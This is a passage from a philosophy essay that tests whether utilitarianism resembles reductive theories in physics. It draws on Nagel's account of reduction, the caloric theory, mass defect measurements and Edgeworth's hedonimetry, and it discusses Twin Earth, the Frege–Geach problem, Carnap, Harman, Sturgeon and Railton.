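- They can say that the same property regulates the words on both planets, and that one population is mistaken about what it is. Horgan and Timmons rule this out when they set up the case, so a realist who takes this line has to argue that the case as described is impossible.
- They can let "right" refer to whatever best fits the moral platitudes that everyone accepts, such as that typical intentional killings are wrong. This allows the two groups to share a subject. But Horgan and Timmons reply that the shared platitudes are too thin to single out one property. Utilitarians and deontologists both accept that murder is wrong.
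- They can keep part of the comparison with water. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) argues that moral terms do refer to kinds and do resist definition, but that people neither defer to scientists about the true nature of goodness nor think they should. If so, the two populations might be talking about the same thing even though different properties have shaped their speech. The price is that nobody can discover what goodness is in the way that chemists discovered what water is.
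- They can accept that the two groups refer to different properties, and explain the quarrel as a practical one about what Ana is to do. This keeps Boyd's account, but it abandons the idea that one side has the moral facts wrong.

Horgan and Timmons themselves treat intuitions about such cases as evidence that could be outweighed by other considerations. Still, the case makes it hard to rely on the analogy with water as it stands. Heathwood mentions another weakness in the analogy: chemists could start by observing samples of water, but nobody has a comparable sample of goodness. Some naturalists, such as Peter Railton and Neil Sinhababu, defend identities of this kind on explanatory grounds, which need separate treatment.

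### Moral sentences inside "if" clauses

The framework reading has difficulties with language too. The best-known one affects non-cognitivists. Philosophers call it the Frege–Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. Consider this argument:

1. Breaking promises is wrong.
2. If breaking promises is wrong, then persuading Ana to break her promise is wrong.
3. Therefore persuading Ana to break her promise is wrong.

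The argument is plainly valid. According to the non-cognitivist, line 1 expresses disapproval of breaking promises. Line 2 does not, since Cleo, who sees nothing wrong with breaking promises, could accept it. So if the meaning of "wrong" lies in the disapproval it expresses, the word seems to change its meaning between the first two lines. The argument would then be invalid, just as "Ben is at the bank; if Ben is at the bank, he can withdraw money" is invalid if the first "bank" means a riverbank and the second means a financial institution.

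This is the serious version of Landesman's complaint against Smart. Smart's example about snakes and reptiles shows that attitudes can clash, but it does not explain what is wrong with someone who accepts lines 1 and 2 and rejects line 3. Smart suggested that a speaker who says "If it rains Smith's action is right" approves of Smith's action in a possible world in which it is raining. He considered possible worlds dubious but thought ethics probably needs them anyway, since it deals with alternative possible actions.

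Smart's suggestion works fairly well when the moral word comes after "then". It does not work for line 2, where the moral word comes after "if", because we would have to consider a world in which breaking promises is wrong, and a non-cognitivist does not think wrongness is a feature that distinguishes one world from another.

Later non-cognitivists have tried to build a logic of attitudes. Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, credits Allan Gibbard with a sophisticated model, and reports that Mark Schroeder showed how the project could be completed but thought the theoretical drawbacks too great. It would be premature to call non-cognitivism incoherent on this ground, but non-cognitivists, unlike realists, need a special account of why the argument is valid.

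People who take the framework reading can avoid much of the problem, because they don't have to be non-cognitivists about every moral sentence. They can say that only the decision to adopt the utilitarian standard expresses an attitude, and that "wrong" is short for "wrong by the utilitarian standard". All three lines are then true or false claims about total well-being, and the argument is valid in the ordinary way. A decathlon official can reason in the same way from "if this throw beats that one, she wins".

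This version faces the objection that Horgan and Timmons raised against Boyd. If a utilitarian means "wrong by my standard" and a deontologist means "wrong by mine", they do not contradict each other when they argue about Ana. On the framework reading, they must instead be disagreeing about which standard to use. I think this is a reasonable description of some moral arguments, but it differs from what most people think they are doing when they argue.

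### What "not true" can mean

The Barefoot Bum would not call utilitarianism true, but Smart, who was a non-cognitivist, saw no reason to avoid the word. He thought that a non-cognitivist who says Smith is good can also say it is true that Smith is good. The non-cognitivist can also say that some of Buddha's moral teachings are true, which tells people that he shares some of the attitudes in them but not which ones.

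This is truth in a minimal sense. To call a statement true is just to endorse it, without adding a theory about what makes it true. Anyone who accepts utilitarianism should be willing to call it true in this sense. It would be very odd to say that Ana ought to go to Cleo but it isn't true that she ought to.

So the claim that utilitarianism is "not true" needs a stronger sense of "true", which is hard to define. Finlay describes how the philosopher Mark Timmons extends the minimal treatment to "fact", "belief" and "assertion". A non-cognitivist can then call it a fact that Ana ought to go to Cleo, and say that those who deny it hold a false belief. The more of this language non-cognitivists adopt, the harder they are to distinguish from realists. Timmons keeps the distinction by adding that moral claims are neither true nor false from a detached perspective, one without moral commitments.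 We can call them true only when we speak as people who have such commitments.

The two bloggers can still defend their position as a claim about explanation. On the framework reading, we can fully explain what it is to accept utilitarianism in terms of people's attitudes, purposes and decisions, without mentioning any moral fact they have detected. That explanation is incomplete on the descriptive reading. The bloggers can no longer establish their position just by pointing out that people choose their moral standards.

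### Carnap on adopting a framework

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed the best-known account of what it means to choose a framework in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), which is about numbers and physical objects, not ethics. He described a linguistic framework as a system of new ways of speaking, with rules for using them, and distinguished two kinds of question.

Internal questions arise within a framework, and its rules determine how to answer them. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is an internal question, and anyone who knows arithmetic can work out that the answer is yes. External questions concern the framework as a whole. "Are there numbers?" has a trivial answer as an internal question, because five is a number. Philosophers who argue about it mean to ask whether numbers are real before anyone adopts the language of numbers. Carnap thought nobody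 had given this question clear factual content. He took it to be a practical question about whether to use the language of numbers, phrased as a theoretical one.

Carnap agreed that facts bear on the practical question of whether to adopt a framework. If a framework is in fact efficient, fruitful and simple to use, that is a good reason to adopt it. But he said the efficiency of our language for physical objects only makes the language advisable, and is not evidence that the world of physical objects is real. The Barefoot Bum took the same view of utilitarianism's reductionism.

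In Ana's case, "Ought Ana to go to Cleo?" is an internal question, which a utilitarian answers by comparing 15 with 13. "Is utilitarianism correct?" is an external question, and the sensible version of it is whether to judge acts by utilitarianism. Ayer had similarly held that moral argument is possible only when people presuppose some system of values.

In other respects ethics is a poor fit. Someone who learns the language of numbers can go on talking about tables and chairs, but someone who adopts utilitarianism has to stop judging acts by Ross's list of duties, at least when the two conflict. People also usually agree about what they want a notation for arithmetic to do, but often disagree about what they want from a moral standard. A utilitarian might recommend his framework because using it would make people happier, but a deontologist could reasonably object that this reason already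 assumes the utilitarian standard.

Moore's question arises again here. "Ought we to adopt utilitarianism?" sounds like a moral question, but Carnap's account treats it as a question about what is advisable. If people still want to ask the moral question, Brandt would count that against the proposal.

W. V. Quine objected to the distinction itself. In *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, Quine (1951) connected it with another dispute between them, about whether there is a sharp line between statements that are true because of their meaning and statements that are true because of facts. Carnap needs such a line to separate the rules of a framework from the claims people make within it. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine argued that no such line exists, and said that giving it up leads to a more pragmatic view of science. Scientists accept electrons partly because theories that include them are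 simple and useful. On Quine's view, they accept numbers for the same sort of reason, so choosing a framework differs only in degree from believing a theory.

Quine also argued that Carnap's external questions are questions about very broad categories, such as numbers, while internal questions are about narrower classes, such as large primes. How broad a category is depends on how someone happens to set up the language, so he thought the difference mattered little.

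Scholars still disagree about how much Quine's criticisms weaken Carnap's position. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that they leave Carnap's central points intact. Morris (2023), in *Carnap and Quine on Ontology and Categories*, thinks Quine was right that external questions are about categories, but wrong that the internal answers to them are always trivial.

If Quine is right, calling utilitarianism a framework does not show that it cannot be true or false. Physicists also choose their theories partly for simplicity and usefulness, and many people think those theories are true. But Quine's view alone gives utilitarians little support, because he thought that a body of theory is justified by fitting experience as a whole. A utilitarian who wants to use this argument has to show that utilitarianism helps to account for something we observe.

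## How a reduction is tested in physics, compared with utilitarianism

The Barefoot Bum thought the connection between reductionism and truth was hard to justify even in physics. He had a point, because physicists have given up several theories that reduced one thing to another. But physicists can usually check a reduction against measurements, and they trust the surviving ones because they passed. It is much less clear what a utilitarian could check a reduction against.

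### Nagel's model and the ideal gas

Philosophers of science still start from the account of reduction in Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). Nagel defines a reduction as explaining one theory, or a set of experimental laws, by another theory. Some reductions are straightforward because both theories use the same terms, as when physicists reduced Galileo's laws of falling bodies to Newton's mechanics. Others are more puzzling because the older theory has a term that the more basic theory lacks. For example, scientists had laws about temperature long before they had a good theory of molecules, and the word "temperature" does not occur in the laws of mechanics.

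Nagel set two formal conditions for these cases. Connectability requires an assumption, called a bridge law, that links the missing term to terms of the more basic theory. Derivability requires that the older laws follow logically from that theory and the bridge law.

His main example was the ideal gas law, which says that the pressure of a gas times its volume is proportional to its temperature. A simplified derivation starts with N molecules, each of mass m, in a cubic box with sides of length L. It assumes that the molecules are tiny, lose no energy when they bounce, and move in all directions equally.

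1. A molecule moves towards one wall at speed v and bounces straight back. Its momentum changes from mv to −mv, so it gives the wall a push of 2mv.
2. The molecule travels to the opposite wall and back, a distance of 2L, before it hits the first wall again. That takes a time of 2L/v, so its average force on the wall is 2mv ÷ (2L/v) = mv²/L.
3. Pressure is force divided by area. The wall has area L² and the box has volume V = L³, so this molecule contributes a pressure of mv²/V.
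4. Adding up all the molecules gives PV = N × (average of mv²). But v is only the speed in one of three directions, and mv² is twice a kinetic energy. If E is the average kinetic energy of a molecule, counting all three directions, then PV = (2/3)NE.

So far the derivation uses only mechanics and an assumption about how the molecules move, and does not involve temperature. The bridge law is E = (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Substituting for E gives PV = (2/3)N × (3/2)kT = NkT, the ideal gas law.

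Nagel asked whether the bridge law is a convention, by which physicists stipulate that temperature measures molecular energy, or a factual hypothesis. It does not follow from the meaning of "temperature", since people can read a thermometer without having heard of molecules. Nagel thought the answer depended on how one sets out the theory. If the bridge law is the only link between molecular motion and anything in the laboratory, nobody can test it, and it works as a convention. But physicists can also calculate the molecules' energy from other data, such as the viscosity of the gas, and then check whether it is proportional to temperature.

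Physicists can also measure the speeds directly. The bridge law implies that nitrogen molecules at 27 °C have a typical speed of about 517 metres per second. In 1920 Otto Stern measured the speed of silver atoms by sending a beam of them across a rotating apparatus and seeing how far the rotation shifted the spot where they landed. His result was close to the speed calculated for silver atoms.

Philosophers still disagree about how to interpret bridge laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* describes readings that range from correlation to identity. On the identity reading, temperature is mean kinetic energy.

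Meeting the two formal conditions is not much of an achievement, because anyone can derive a law from premises chosen for the purpose. Nagel said that if the gas law were the only experimental law that followed from the molecular theory, the theory would be "dead wood from which only artificially suspended fruit could be gathered". He gave two reasons why the theory was much better than that.

Physicists could use the theory to correct the law they had started with. Real gases depart from PV = NkT, especially when they are close to turning into liquid. If we drop the assumption that molecules take up no space and exert no pull on one another, we get van der Waals's law. For one mole of gas this is (P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT, where a accounts for the attraction between molecules, b accounts for their size, and R is Boltzmann's constant multiplied by the number of molecules in a mole. Van der Waals's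 law fits real gases considerably better.

The other reason was that unrelated experiments gave closely matching numbers. Physicists can work out how many molecules are in a given amount of gas from its thermal behaviour, from the jittering of small particles in a liquid, or from the structure of crystals. The agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if there were no molecules.

### Constituents and deeper laws

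"Reductionism" in physics can mean two things, which the physicist Steven Weinberg called grand and petty reductionism in The New York Review of Books in 1995. Petty reductionism is the view that things behave as they do because of the properties of their constituents. A diamond is hard, for instance, because its carbon atoms fit together neatly. Grand reductionism is the view that nature is the way it is because of simple universal laws, to which all other scientific laws reduce. For example, Einstein explained Newton's theory of gravitation by a deeper principle, without saying anything about what gravitating objects are made of.

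Weinberg defended only grand reductionism. He thought petty reductionism was probably finished in physics, because physicists can no longer say precisely which particles are made of which. Loosely speaking, a proton consists of three quarks, but a quark viewed very closely is surrounded by a cloud of other particles, occasionally including protons.

Utilitarianism partly resembles both kinds of reductionism. The claim that the value of the friends' Saturday is the sum of its value for Ana, Ben and Cleo resembles petty reductionism. The claim that every duty follows from one principle resembles grand reductionism, and it doesn't require adding anything up. Kant, for example, also tried to derive all duties from a single principle. So when people say that utilitarianism explains things the way physics does, it matters which kind they mean. The sum over individuals, which is distinctive of utilitarianism,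 resembles petty reductionism, which Weinberg did not think worth defending.

Weinberg did not think his view of physics extended to ethics. Near the end of the article, he wrote that it is not appropriate to call moral statements true or false.

The physicist P. W. Anderson raised the best-known objection to reductionism from within physics. In *More Is Different* (1972), he accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that knowing those laws would let anyone reconstruct the world from them. New kinds of behaviour appear in large systems, and he considered the research needed to find them just as fundamental.

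One of Anderson's examples was the ammonia molecule, which chemists picture as a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen keeps slipping through to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. In any state that does not change with time, the two pyramids are mixed equally, so strictly speaking the molecule has no top or bottom. Similar but heavier molecules flip more slowly, and a sugar molecule never flips. He challenged his readers to predict ammonia's behaviour from the laws of quantum mechanics without first imagining the pyramid. He also pointed out that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance, 30 years before anyone did.

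Trivialknot may still be right that a powerful enough simulation could predict everything, but Anderson's argument shows how little of physics proceeds that way. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911 by experiment rather than calculation. He cooled mercury and observed that its electrical resistance disappeared, so later theorists knew what they had to explain. A utilitarian can likewise observe that people became happier after a change in the law. But it is doubtful that anyone can observe that the change was right and then look for the explanation, as physicists did with superconductivity.

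### Two reductions that failed

In the late eighteenth century many scientists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Its particles repelled one another and were attracted to ordinary matter. The amount of heat in a body was the amount of caloric in it, and nobody could create or destroy caloric.

This reduction of heat to constituents was quite successful. It explained why things expand when they get hotter (the extra caloric pushes their atoms apart) and why melting ice absorbs heat without warming up (the caloric combines with the ice). It also correctly predicted the temperature of a mixture of hot and cold water. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the theory to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound, which was about 15% too low.

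But the caloric theory had trouble explaining heat from friction. In 1798 Count Rumford reported on experiments at the arsenal in Munich, where he had a blunt tool bore into a brass cannon under water. After two and a half hours the water boiled, and the supply of heat showed no sign of running out. Supporters of caloric could say that the borer was squeezing caloric out of the metal. If so, the shavings should have had less capacity for heat than ordinary brass, but Rumford compared the two and found no difference. He concluded that heat could not be a material substance, because a body could supply it without limit.

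Most scientists kept the caloric theory for several more decades. In the 1840s James Joule used falling weights to turn paddles in a container of water and measured how much the water warmed up. He found that about 772 foot-pounds of work heated one pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, and he got nearly the same figure when he used friction in mercury or between pieces of iron. This showed that work could produce heat at a fixed rate, which contradicted the caloric theory's claim that heat can't be created. Nagel notes that experiments on this rate encouraged theorists to look for a closer connection between heat and mechanics.

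The molecular theory that replaced caloric also had problems. Under the equipartition theorem of classical physics, a molecule's average energy is divided equally among its different ways of moving. More exactly, each squared term in the formula for its energy, such as ½mv² for movement in one direction, averages ½kT. Each term then adds ½R to the heat capacity of a mole of gas, the energy needed to warm it by one degree at constant volume.

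For gases made of single atoms, the theorem gives 3/2 R, which agrees with experiment. Nitrogen and oxygen molecules have two atoms each, and the calculation is as follows:

| Motion | Squared terms | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Movement in three directions | 3 | 3/2 R |
| Rotation about two axes | 2 | R |
| Vibration of the two atoms along the bond | 2 | R |
| Total | 7 | 7/2 R |

In ordinary units, 7/2 R is 29.1 joules per degree. The measured value at room temperature is about 20.8, or 5/2 R. James Clerk Maxwell, one of the theory's founders, called this discrepancy its greatest difficulty yet.

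Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the two atoms might be rigidly joined, which removes the vibration and gives 5/2 R. But there was other evidence that molecules vibrate, and nothing in classical mechanics explained why the vibrations should take up no heat. Quantum mechanics later explained this. A molecule can vibrate only with certain amounts of energy, and in nitrogen the first step up is about eleven times kT at room temperature, so very few molecules reach it. In a much hotter gas, more of them do, and the heat capacity rises towards 7/2 R.

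Both theories explained heat in terms of small constituents, and so did the theories that replaced them. Scientists kept and later rejected the two earlier theories because of measurements, not because the theories were reductive. They could measure how much heat a cannon or a flask of nitrogen took in without knowing anything about its smallest parts.

### Testing whether parts add up

We can also test additivity. For volumes, this takes only a measuring cylinder. If you mix 50 ml of water with 50 ml of pure alcohol, you get about 96 ml of liquid instead of 100 ml, because the molecules pack together more closely.

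Nagel gives several examples of quantities that combine other than by simple addition. A force of 3 units to the north and one of 4 units to the east act together like a single force of 5 units. A body's density is not, in any useful sense, the sum of the densities of its parts. According to relativity theory, speeds add only approximately. If a spaceship moves away from the Earth at half the speed of light and fires a probe forwards at half the speed of light relative to the ship, the probe's speed relative to the Earth is (0.5 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.8 times the speed of light. Simple addition would give the full speed of light. Nagel concludes that nobody can settle in advance which rule of combination, if any, applies to a given quantity.

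Mass is a more surprising case. The deuteron, the nucleus of heavy hydrogen, consists of one proton and one neutron. Physicists use Einstein's equation E = mc² to give the masses of such particles in MeV, a unit of energy. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2012) gives 938.272 MeV for the proton, 939.565 MeV for the neutron and 1875.613 MeV for the deuteron.

Proton + neutron = 938.272 + 939.565 = 1877.837 MeV

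Sum − deuteron = 1877.837 − 1875.613 = 2.224 MeV

When a proton captures a neutron, they form a deuteron and release 2.224 MeV, the binding energy, as a gamma ray. The deuteron is about 0.12% lighter than the separate proton and neutron.

This test is partly circular. According to the 2024 edition of the same tables, their compilers calculate the neutron's mass from the deuteron's mass and binding energy, assuming Einstein's equation, so the figures were bound to match. But physicists measure the deuteron's mass and binding energy separately. The review *The deuteron* describes how they get the mass of deuterium by comparing how fast ions circle in a magnetic trap, and the binding energy from the gamma rays.

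For a real test we need a comparison in which the neutron's mass cancels out. An atom of silicon-28 and an atom of deuterium together contain 15 protons, 15 neutrons and 15 electrons. So do an atom of silicon-29 and an atom of ordinary hydrogen. If mass were strictly additive, the two pairs would have the same mass, but the first pair is heavier by about 6.25 MeV. This excess should equal the energy released when silicon-28 captures a neutron minus the energy released when hydrogen does, and physicists can measure those two energies separately.

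Rainville, Thompson and colleagues (2005), in *World Year of Physics*, carried out this kind of test with isotopes of silicon and sulphur. According to Florida State University's *FSU physicist helps put Einstein’s most famous equation to the test*, one group measured the gamma rays while another, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, measured the masses. Their results agreed to within 0.00004%. Physicists therefore know that masses do not simply add up, how large the correction is, and where the missing mass went.

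### Edgeworth's comparison with energy

The economist F. Y. Edgeworth made the most ambitious attempt to treat utilitarianism like a branch of physics. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he compared the greatest happiness with the principles of maximum energy in mechanics. Joseph-Louis Lagrange had shown that a single condition on a complicated system's energy, added up over time, can describe its motion. Edgeworth thought that pleasure added up over time played the same role in ethics, and he hoped that "social mechanics" would one day rank with celestial mechanics.

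He admitted in a footnote that he used "maximum" loosely, to cover cases in which the physical quantity is at a minimum or merely stationary. That does little harm in mechanics, but a utilitarian has to distinguish the greatest happiness from the least.

Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase that a person can notice. He counted every such increase as equal, whoever has it, and called this equality "a first principle incapable of proof". The amount of pleasure then depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts and how many people share it. If Cleo is three units above neutral for two hours and Ben is two units above neutral for four hours, the total is (3 × 2) + (2 × 4) = 14. Edgeworth said that a census could count the people and clocks could measure the time, but he admitted that intensity was difficult to measure.

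In an appendix on hedonimetry, the measurement of pleasure, Edgeworth asked readers to grant him an ideal instrument that would continuously record how much pleasure a person felt. He thought he was asking for no more than people already granted to the science of energy. The economist William Stanley Jevons, reviewing the book in the same year, said that Edgeworth fearlessly applied the methods of physics "to illustrate, if not solve" the problems of pleasure.

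Suppose somebody builds Edgeworth's instrument and finds that Ben can distinguish 10 steps between misery and bliss, while Cleo can distinguish 20. Edgeworth's rule counts every step equally, so Cleo has twice Ben's capacity for happiness. Another rule counts everyone's full range equally, so each of Ben's steps is worth two of Cleo's. The instrument would give the same readings under either rule. The choice matters because Edgeworth argued that people with a greater capacity for pleasure should sometimes get a larger share of resources.

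Edgeworth also suggested something like a bridge law, that pleasure always accompanies a certain kind of energy in the nervous system. This is a factual hypothesis that scientists could in principle test. But it links pleasure to physiology, while utilitarians need a link between pleasure and what is good or right.

If a planet did not move as Lagrange's principle requires, physicists would have to change the principle or find a force they had missed. People often fail to maximise total happiness, but utilitarians conclude that people often act wrongly, not that their principle is mistaken.

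### Utilitarianism beside these cases

Physicists can measure a whole without measuring its parts, so they can find out when a sum over the parts is wrong. A pressure gauge works without counting molecules, and a magnetic trap measures the mass of a deuterium ion without taking it apart. We have no such instrument for the value of the friends' Saturday. If Ana goes to Cleo, we say that value is 15 because we added 4, 2 and 9, and we can check it only by looking at those numbers again.

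Physicists can defend subtracting the binding energy from the sum of the masses because they measure that energy separately. Someone who thinks a broken promise is bad in itself might subtract three points from Ana's total of 15 in the earlier example, but they have no separate measurement to determine whether the right correction is three points, ten or none.

Utilitarians make predictions that can fail. Ana might predict that Cleo's day will be worth 9 with her company, and it might turn out to be worth only 6. The total would then be 12 rather than 15, and Ana ought to have kept her promise. But her mistake would be a factual one about Cleo. It wouldn't count against the principle that Ana should produce the larger total, and it is hard to think of any measurement of well-being that would.

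The bridge law is the hardest part of a physical reduction for utilitarianism to match. We can test whether temperature is proportional to molecular energy because we can measure temperature with a thermometer and measure the molecules separately. To test in the same way whether goodness is pleasure, we would need a way to detect goodness that did not already assume the answer.

A utilitarian could try to avoid the problem by redefining "good" as "pleasant". Nagel considered the same move for temperature. He agreed that physicists may redefine the word as "mean kinetic energy", but the gas law was about temperature in the old sense, which thermometers measure. To explain that law, physicists still have to show that temperature in the old sense corresponds to mean kinetic energy. Likewise, redefining "good" does not show that the things people used to call good are the pleasant ones.

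### Whether the contrast is overdrawn

This comparison is arguably too favorable to physics, partly because physicists also rely on simplicity. The physicist George Ellis objected that reductionism, the claim that everything reduces to physics, even human emotions, is unprovable and has no predictive power. Gentile (2006), in *Physics, reductionism, and the real world*, replied that reductionism has worked every time anyone could test it, so we can infer that it always works. He compared this inference to drawing marbles from a bag. If every marble so far has been blue, we could conclude that all marbles are blue, or that they are blue before 2006 and green afterwards. Both theories fit what we have seen, but we prefer the first because it is simpler.

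Smart made a similar argument about the mind. In a 1959 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he cited Ockham's razor, the rule against assuming more than one needs, as a reason to think that mental states are nothing over and above physical ones. If simplicity can support a reductive theory of the mind, perhaps it can also support a reductive theory of ethics. Smart did not argue for utilitarianism that way, and later presented it as the expression of an attitude.

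Ernest Gellner, in a passage reproduced in the online notebook *Reductionism*, traced reductionism to what we expect of an explanation rather than to anything in the world. He thought a genuine explanation has to show how something follows from neutral, impersonal elements. If he was right, physicists look for reductions for much the same reason that utilitarians do.

Bridge laws can be conventions. If physicists may stipulate that temperature measures molecular energy, it seems unfair to object when utilitarians stipulate that goodness measures pleasure.

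Physicists protect their basic principles too. Nagel observed that if the molecular theory failed to fit some gas, physicists would first change the theory's more specific assumptions, such as the size of the molecules, and leave Newton's laws alone. This is rather like Ana revising her estimate of Cleo's day but keeping the utilitarian principle.

These are good points, but they narrow the gap between physics and utilitarianism less than they seem to. In Gentile's example, we use simplicity to choose between theories that both fit the marbles we have already seen. If we kept pulling out red marbles, we could not believe they were blue, however simple that theory was. The caloric theory was also simple, but Joule's experiments still refuted it. Gellner may be right about why we look for reductive explanations, but the heat capacity of nitrogen did not depend on our preference for them.

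Physicists can adopt a convention about temperature because their theory can be tested by experiment in many other ways. If they stipulate one link, measurements of viscosity, heat flow and the jittering of small particles can still reveal an error. Utilitarianism has no other links like these, so if its one bridge law is a convention, the whole theory is untested in just the way Nagel had in mind when he wrote about dead wood. Physicists protected Newton's laws for a long time but eventually gave them up for molecules, partly because of results like the molar heat capacity of nitrogen, which is lower by R than those laws predict.

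The most promising reply for a utilitarian is that we have independent access to the whole, because most people can judge that one outcome is better than another, or that an act is wrong, without adding anything up. If such judgments are observations, we can test utilitarianism against them, and its simplicity might then count in its favour as it does for theories in physics. But a thermometer reads 20 degrees because of the temperature of the room. To treat moral judgments as readings, a utilitarian would have to show that people make them because of the moral facts.

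## Whether moral facts explain anything we observe

People often explain events in moral terms. The encyclopedia entry *Moral Explanations* gives the example of historians who say that the injustice of slavery contributed to its end. If some of these explanations are good, we have reason to believe in moral facts, much as physicists have reason to believe in protons.

### Harman's cat and Sturgeon's reply

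Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, started with the principle that it is better for one person to die than for five to die, which most utilitarians would accept. Suppose a doctor can save either one badly injured patient or five others. It seems right to save the five, which confirms the principle. But suppose five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man has come in for routine tests. The doctor could kill him and use his organs to save all five. Harman thought she surely must not, so this case counts against the principle.

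We can test moral principles against our judgments about cases, much as scientists test theories against observations. Harman allowed that we can even observe wrongness, in a sense. Someone who turns a corner and finds children setting fire to a cat does not have to work out that it is wrong. Similarly, a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber thinks "There goes a proton" without conscious reasoning. Both rely on concepts and beliefs they already have.

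The physicist's and the witness's judgments have different kinds of explanation. We explain the physicist's thought by assuming that a proton went through the chamber and left the trail. If his training and expectations could explain the thought equally well, it would not be evidence of a proton. We explain the witness's thought by referring to the children, the cat and her moral sensibility, which may come from her upbringing. We do not seem to need the assumption that burning cats really is wrong. A principle against causing unnecessary suffering may explain why the act is wrong, but it does not explain why anyone thinks so.

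Like moral facts, numbers do not affect our senses, but mathematics has indirect support from observation because physicists use it to explain what they observe. Harman thought ethics lacked this support because he could find no observation that anyone needed a purely moral assumption to explain.

Nicholas Sturgeon, a moral realist at Cornell University, replied with a test that a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have been the same even if the assumption had been false. Sturgeon thought many moral assumptions are relevant by this test. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews, so his depravity is relevant to explaining what he did. Lecture notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) apply the same reasoning to the cat. If the children's act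 had not been wrong, it would not have been gratuitously cruel, and the witness would not have condemned it.

Someone on Harman's side might ask us to imagine the children treating the cat in exactly the same way but not being wrong to do so. The witness would presumably still condemn them. But Sturgeon could call this comparison unfair, because if the physicist had seen the same trail without a proton, he would still have thought there was one.

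A stronger reply is that passing the test is not enough. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of Charles, who believes that Alice is good because she kept her word when it was hard. Once we have explained his belief by what Alice did, her goodness seems to add nothing to the explanation. Similarly, we can often say that if the barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm, but the barometer did not cause the storm.

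Sturgeon also assumed, for the sake of argument, that there are moral facts. His test shows that people who already believe in moral facts can fit them into their explanations, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to believe in them.

Harman conceded that we could have evidence about wrongness if we could reduce it to facts that explain what we observe. Nobody ever meets the average American citizen, but we have evidence about him because we can define facts about him in terms of facts about actual citizens. Sinhababu (2018) reports in *Ethical Reductionism* that Harman repeated this concession in 1986, when discussing Jane, who sees Albert beat his cat. If wrongness is identical to causing pain, and the cat's pain explains Jane's disapproval, then the wrongness of Albert's act explains her disapproval. But Harman knew of no simple and precise reduction of this kind.

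### Railton's reduction

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, made the most detailed attempt to supply one. He began with what is good for a single person. Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and wants a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated and milk will make him worse. Railton asks us to imagine Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons perfectly. Asked what he would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position, Lonnie-Plus would choose clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie. The facts about Lonnie's condition make the liquids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus is only a device for identifying his interests.

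A person's good, in this sense, can explain what happens to him. Another traveller, Tad, is equally dehydrated but wants water, drinks it and recovers, while Lonnie drinks his milk and feels worse, however sure he was that it would help. Interests can also change what people want. Lonnie buys some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and he feels better the next day. After several such trips he starts to want clear drinks whenever he is ill, even if he never learns why they work.

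Railton then extended the account from one person to many. He held that an act or arrangement is right if people would rationally approve of it when they had full and vivid information and counted everyone's interests equally. He called such acts and arrangements rational from a social point of view.

It may seem odd to explain an event by what ought to have been the case, but builders do it. A roof collapses under snow, and a builder says that the rafters ought to have been two inches by eight rather than two by six. "Ought" here is short for what the roof needed in order to stay up. Railton thought that "right" could play a similar part in explaining social unrest:

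1. A social arrangement discounts the interests of some group.
2. Members of the group do badly. They may become alienated or lose morale even if everyone, including them, believes that the arrangement is just.
3. When repression weakens or the group finds a way to organise, its members press for change.
4. The society's norms come to give their interests more weight, so the norms move closer to what is right.

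His historical examples include rebellions against feudal estates and campaigns for the vote, civil rights and collective bargaining. He expected norms to improve earliest where almost everyone has similar interests and can harm almost everyone else. Consistent with this, societies settled on rules against theft and aggression more readily than on rules against slavery or caste. He did not expect steady progress, noting that plantation slavery in the New World arose late in history and lasted for centuries.

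Sinclair (2006), in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, objected that people's unmet interests explain the unrest, and that calling the arrangement wrong adds nothing. He considered three things that "discounting" interests might mean:

| Meaning of "discounting" | Is it the same as wrongness? | Does it explain unrest? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the interests unmet | No, because even the best arrangement may leave some interests unmet | Yes |
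| Not counting them equally when making decisions | Plausibly | No, because the group may do well anyway |
| Both | Plausibly | Only because the interests are unmet |

For the second row, Sinclair imagined a rich society whose lawmakers think only about high earners but whose laws happen to satisfy everyone. Nobody there has much reason to rebel. For the third row, he compared two societies that leave the same interests unmet, only one of which considered those interests before deciding. The people who lose out would be about equally discontented in both.

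Ana's choice between Ben and Cleo is a smaller example of the same thing. If the table measures interests and the right act is the one that serves them best, Ana ought to go to Cleo. Ben will still have to move house without her, and he may well be annoyed. His unmet interest explains the annoyance, although Ana has done nothing wrong.

Railton needs wrongness to be the property that explains unrest, and Sinclair's three cases suggest that it isn't. Railton could reply that a property can still explain things after it has been reduced. Physicists reduced chemical valence, an atom's capacity to form bonds, to facts about atomic structure, and chemists still use valence to explain how atoms combine. This comparison would help Railton only if wrongness itself explained unrest, as valence itself explains how atoms combine.

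Infants, future generations and animals have interests but cannot defend them by putting pressure on a society's norms, as a group with the power to strike or rebel can. Railton saw this problem for children and future generations, and suggested that other people come to identify with their interests. But his mechanism seems to favour arrangements that satisfy whoever can cause trouble, which may be quite different from arrangements that count everyone equally.

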